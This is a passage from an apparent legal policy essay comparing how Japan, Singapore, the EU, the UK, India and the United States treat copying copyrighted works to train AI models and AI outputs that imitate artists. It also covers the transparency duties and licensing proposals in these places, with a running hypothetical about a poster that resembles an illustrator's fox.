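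Since Japan amended its Copyright Act in 2018, Article 30-4 has let anyone use a work, to the extent necessary, if their purpose is not to "enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work" or to let somebody else enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, as it might if a developer copied a database that the owner sells for data analysis.

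Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis". This includes using a program to extract and analyse information from a work, and using a work as an example to "improve the functioning of a computer program". The Act illustrates the second use with training a program to recognise images. The user must have lawful access to the work and may not use the copies for anything else, and a contract cannot override the exception.

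| | EU, Article 4 | Japan, Article 30-4 | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Analysing text and data to generate information | Anything other than enjoying the work's expression | Analysing works, or using them as examples to improve a program |
| Can owners opt out? | Yes | No | No |
| Likely hard case | A model trained to produce pictures or stories | Fine-tuning meant to reproduce an artist's expression | Copies that also serve another purpose |

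None of the three depends on a definition of AI. A phone maker that trains its camera software on other people's photographs gets the same treatment as the developer of an image model, and a court does not have to decide whether either program "infers" anything.

The difficulty shifts to the purpose of the copying. A model's weights record patterns and correlations, which fits the EU definition well. But a company trains an image model to draw, and a drawing is not information in the usual sense. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of March 10, noted "ambiguities" in how the directive applies to generative AI and asked for quick clarification.

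Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company* gives an example of a rule on training that leaves the infringement test alone. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he thinks the text and data mining exception generally lets developers train language models on protected works. He regards training as copying, so a developer outside the exception would need permission. He also concluded that the three-step test, a general limit on EU copyright exceptions, including pastiche, does not require a different reading. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that, in his view, the exception's lawful access requirement excludes obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. Meta's downloads in *Kadrey* would therefore probably have fallen outside the exception, although a US judge excused them as fair use.

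The Court may take the Advocate General's advice to leave the question open, but Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that Hungarian courts have sent it two more cases on generative AI. The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI in 2025 accepted that the exception can cover copies a developer makes to assemble training data, but not song lyrics that remain in the model, because storing a song goes beyond extracting information about it.

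Disputes like this one are hard, but they are easier to decide fairly than a dispute about Cara's tool would be. The developer knows what it copied and why, and it can take legal advice before it starts. Cara may never learn what the model was trained on, and if she does, it will be after she has hung up her poster.

### Japan's guidance on outputs

In March 2024 a committee advising Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on AI and copyright. The guidance does not bind courts, but it is unusually direct about outputs. Under the guidance, an AI output infringes under the same two conditions as a human work. The output must be similar to the earlier work in its creative expression, and it must rely on that work, a requirement close to copying in fact.

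Cara's festival fox meets the first condition. For the second, reliance, the committee distinguished three situations. If the user knew the earlier work, she relied on it. If she did not know it but the developer trained the model on it, a court would normally presume reliance, though the defendant could rebut this by showing that the model is technically unable to output the expression in its training works. If the user did not know the work and the developer did not train the model on it, the likeness is a coincidence and does not infringe.

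Cara would therefore infringe in Japan too, although she had never seen the picture book. The consequences would be milder than in the United States, because Japan awards damages only for intentional or negligent infringement. The illustrator could make Cara take the poster down, but might get no damages if Cara had no reason to suspect that the book existed. That seems fairer than US statutory damages, and Japan reached it without a special rule for AI.

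The committee treated style as an idea, so the badger on a bicycle would be lawful. Style matters somewhat more at the training stage. A developer who fine-tunes a model on one artist's works to reproduce the creative expression they share loses the protection of Article 30-4, because the purpose is partly enjoyment, but a developer who wants only the style keeps it. A Japanese court dealing with a model like the one built from Hollie Mengert's 32 illustrations would have to decide whether the developer wanted the shared expression or only the style, a question Sobel found unpredictable in US law. The Agency's July 2024 checklist for developers and users takes the same approach.

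Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief financed by Meta, defends liberal mining rules by arguing that copyright still protects creators when a system generates something. That is true of the fox, but it doesn't help an artist whose style the model imitates, because copyright does not stop the badger in any of these places. An exception can help her only by letting her refuse mining, and of the three, only the EU's does that.

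Opting out of training may not achieve much. A reservation on the illustrator's own website does not obviously cover a copy of her fox that a fan posted elsewhere. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes a study of a possible registry that would use digital fingerprints, which could identify a picture wherever it appears. But the registry would not identify her imitators' pictures, so a model could still learn her style from those.

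### Duties on AI companies

The EU's AI Act adds two copyright duties for companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for finding and respecting copyright owners' reservations of rights. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties through its AI Office took effect in August 2026.

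The summary follows a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. A developer describes its public and private datasets, names the large public ones, and lists the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped. A smaller company lists the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list would probably include a big art-sharing site where an illustrator posts her pictures, but is unlikely to include a small site of her own. It does not identify individual works. The Commission recommends that developers answer copyright owners' questions about particular domains, but does not oblige them to.

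The European Parliament went much further, asking for an itemised list of every protected work and for a rule under which courts would presume that a developer had used a work if the developer had not been fully transparent. The Commission replied only that it would explore whether further mechanisms are needed.

A voluntary code of practice under the AI Act deals more directly with outputs. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to reducing the risk that systems built on their models will generate infringing material. The ordinary test still decides what is infringing, so a signatory would have a reason to block the fox but not the badger. When Parliament asked the Commission to explore measures against infringing outputs, it likewise insisted that such measures should not prevent lawful outputs, including parody and pastiche.

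Four US senators from both parties introduced the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, in July 2025. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that two representatives introduced a House version in January 2026. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand answers from developers, whereas the CLEAR Act would make developers file notices without being asked.

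The copyright owner files a proposed subpoena with the clerk of any federal trial court, along with a sworn statement of a "subjective good faith belief" that a developer trained a generative model on the owner's work. If the papers are in order, the clerk issues the subpoena without a judge's approval. The developer must then hand over copies of the works it used, or records that identify them with certainty. Owners can ask only about their own works, must keep the answer confidential, and risk sanctions for asking in bad faith. If the developer does not comply, a court will presume that it copied the work unless the developer proves otherwise.

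The illustrator could then see a developer's training records without suing first, and the presumption would remove much of the advantage a developer might gain by throwing its records away. But the presumption would prove only that the developer copied her book in training. She would still have to show that an output took protected expression. The notched ear and the checked lid would show this for the fox, but she could do nothing about the badger picture, even after learning that the developer had used her book. Even her claim over the training would depend on fair use because, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle* points out, the bill does not settle whether training requires consent, payment or a licence.

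The TRAIN Act defines a generative AI model as one that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content. The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025) quotes almost the same definition from a 2024 state law. This wording is no more precise than the CLEAR Act's definitions, but applying it too broadly would do little harm, because a phone maker wrongly treated as a generative AI developer would only have to search its records.

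The bill's definition suits style imitation better than the European one in one respect. It covers third parties' variations on a model, and it counts fine-tuning as a modification that can make someone a developer. A person who sold a model fine-tuned on Mengert's drawings would have to answer her subpoena. The Reddit user who gave such a model away might be exempt under an exclusion for noncommercial end users. The EU's duties would probably apply to neither of them, because a model built to imitate one illustrator is hardly general-purpose.

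### Payment for training outside the United States

The European Parliament's resolution also called for a new legal framework for licensing. Members wanted voluntary collective licences for each creative sector and asked the Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses. They opposed letting developers train on everything in exchange for a flat fee. They also wanted EU copyright law to apply to any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained, and wanted models that do not comply kept off the market. Applying EU law wherever training took place is meant to close the kind of gap that led Getty to drop its training claim in London.

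The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, but it has no immediate legal effect. Communia's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) called the resolution incoherent and without a clear way forward. The Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive, and The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported that the Commission would take comments on AI and other subjects until November 3, the day Szpunar delivered his opinion.

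In that review the Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make their work easier for AI companies to access. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that these aims conflict, and that individual licences cannot reconcile them because deals happen between the largest developers and the largest copyright owners. It proposes collective payment instead. Its point about licences seems right for illustrators, since someone who draws picture books usually cannot negotiate with an AI developer as a record company can.

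An Indian government committee went further and proposed a compulsory scheme. Under a "mandatory blanket license", developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and creators and copyright owners would have a statutory right to payment, according to the International Publishers Association's *Copyright updates AI copyright cases in India and Zambia*. The association and its Indian member objected in February 2026 that this would eliminate direct licensing. The scheme resembles the American piano-roll licence of 1909, but Congress required payment for an act, whereas the Indian proposal covers "the training of AI Systems", so somebody would have to decide which software the royalty applies to.

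The UK's copyright exception for computational analysis covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies train commercially unless copyright owners opted out, but Tech Jacks Solutions reports that it dropped the proposal under sustained pressure from publishers and the creative industries. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain therefore still needs permission. This gives owners limited protection, because a company can train abroad and, unless Getty's appeal succeeds, bring the finished model into Britain.

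Payment for training might not bring an imitated artist much money. Suppose developers paid $1 billion into a fund, and a collecting society divided it equally among the 5.85 billion captioned pictures in LAION's collection. Each picture would earn about 17 cents, so an illustrator with 200 pictures there would receive about $34, however many users imitated her style. To pay her more for being imitated, the society would have to measure how much each artist's work contributed to the outputs, which is nearly the calculation that makes Liang and Lu's proposed test so hard to apply. It could count prompts that name her, but that would miss users like Dev, who describe her ink line and her rain without naming her.

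### The choices before Congress

The Congressional Research Service lists three American proposals that would impose civil liability for training on some or all copyrighted material: the COPIED Media Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, and a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Such liability could help the illustrator more than any disclosure rule. If using her book without consent were unlawful in itself, she could sue the developer even though the badger doesn't infringe. Developers might then leave her work out or pay for it, but they could still train on her imitators' work.

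These proposals would also bring back the definition problem in a more serious form. Fair use can excuse a scholar who copies ten thousand novels to study them statistically. If the same copying led to liability whenever the software counted as AI, the scholar's liability would depend on how the software was classified, much as Cara's would under an AI-specific infringement rule. Here, though, the people at risk would mostly be companies and researchers who know what they copied.

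The service's other options include the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts, a statute on when training is fair use, and waiting for the courts. It also surveys ways to license training data if fair use does not cover training. One scholar thinks collecting societies, compulsory licences or opt-out tools might create a workable market, but another doubts that collecting societies are practical for AI. The Copyright Office has reservations about compulsory licences and opt-outs and would let voluntary licensing develop without government intervention for now. It notes that some AI systems have been trained entirely on licensed or public domain works. None of the options the service describes would change how a court compares an output with an earlier work.

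The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, sent to Congress as advice on March 20, 2026, states the administration's belief that training on copyrighted works is lawful, acknowledges that others disagree, and advises Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision. It came two days after Senator Marsha Blackburn released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft, and Alston & Bird lists copyright among the points on which the two differ. The framework also suggests that Congress consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability, while leaving open when a licence is required. Collective bargaining would help illustrators, who have little power alone, but a developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to bargain with them.

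The same document applies a version of technology neutrality to state laws. It advises that states should not unduly burden people's use of AI "for activity that would be lawful if performed without AI". Ana can lawfully paint a badger by hand in a living illustrator's style and sell it, so a state that penalised only Cara's AI-generated version would probably break that principle. The advice concerns the states and would not stop Congress from passing the CREATOR Act. The administration also makes an exception to the principle by asking Congress to consider protecting people against AI-generated replicas of their voice and likeness.
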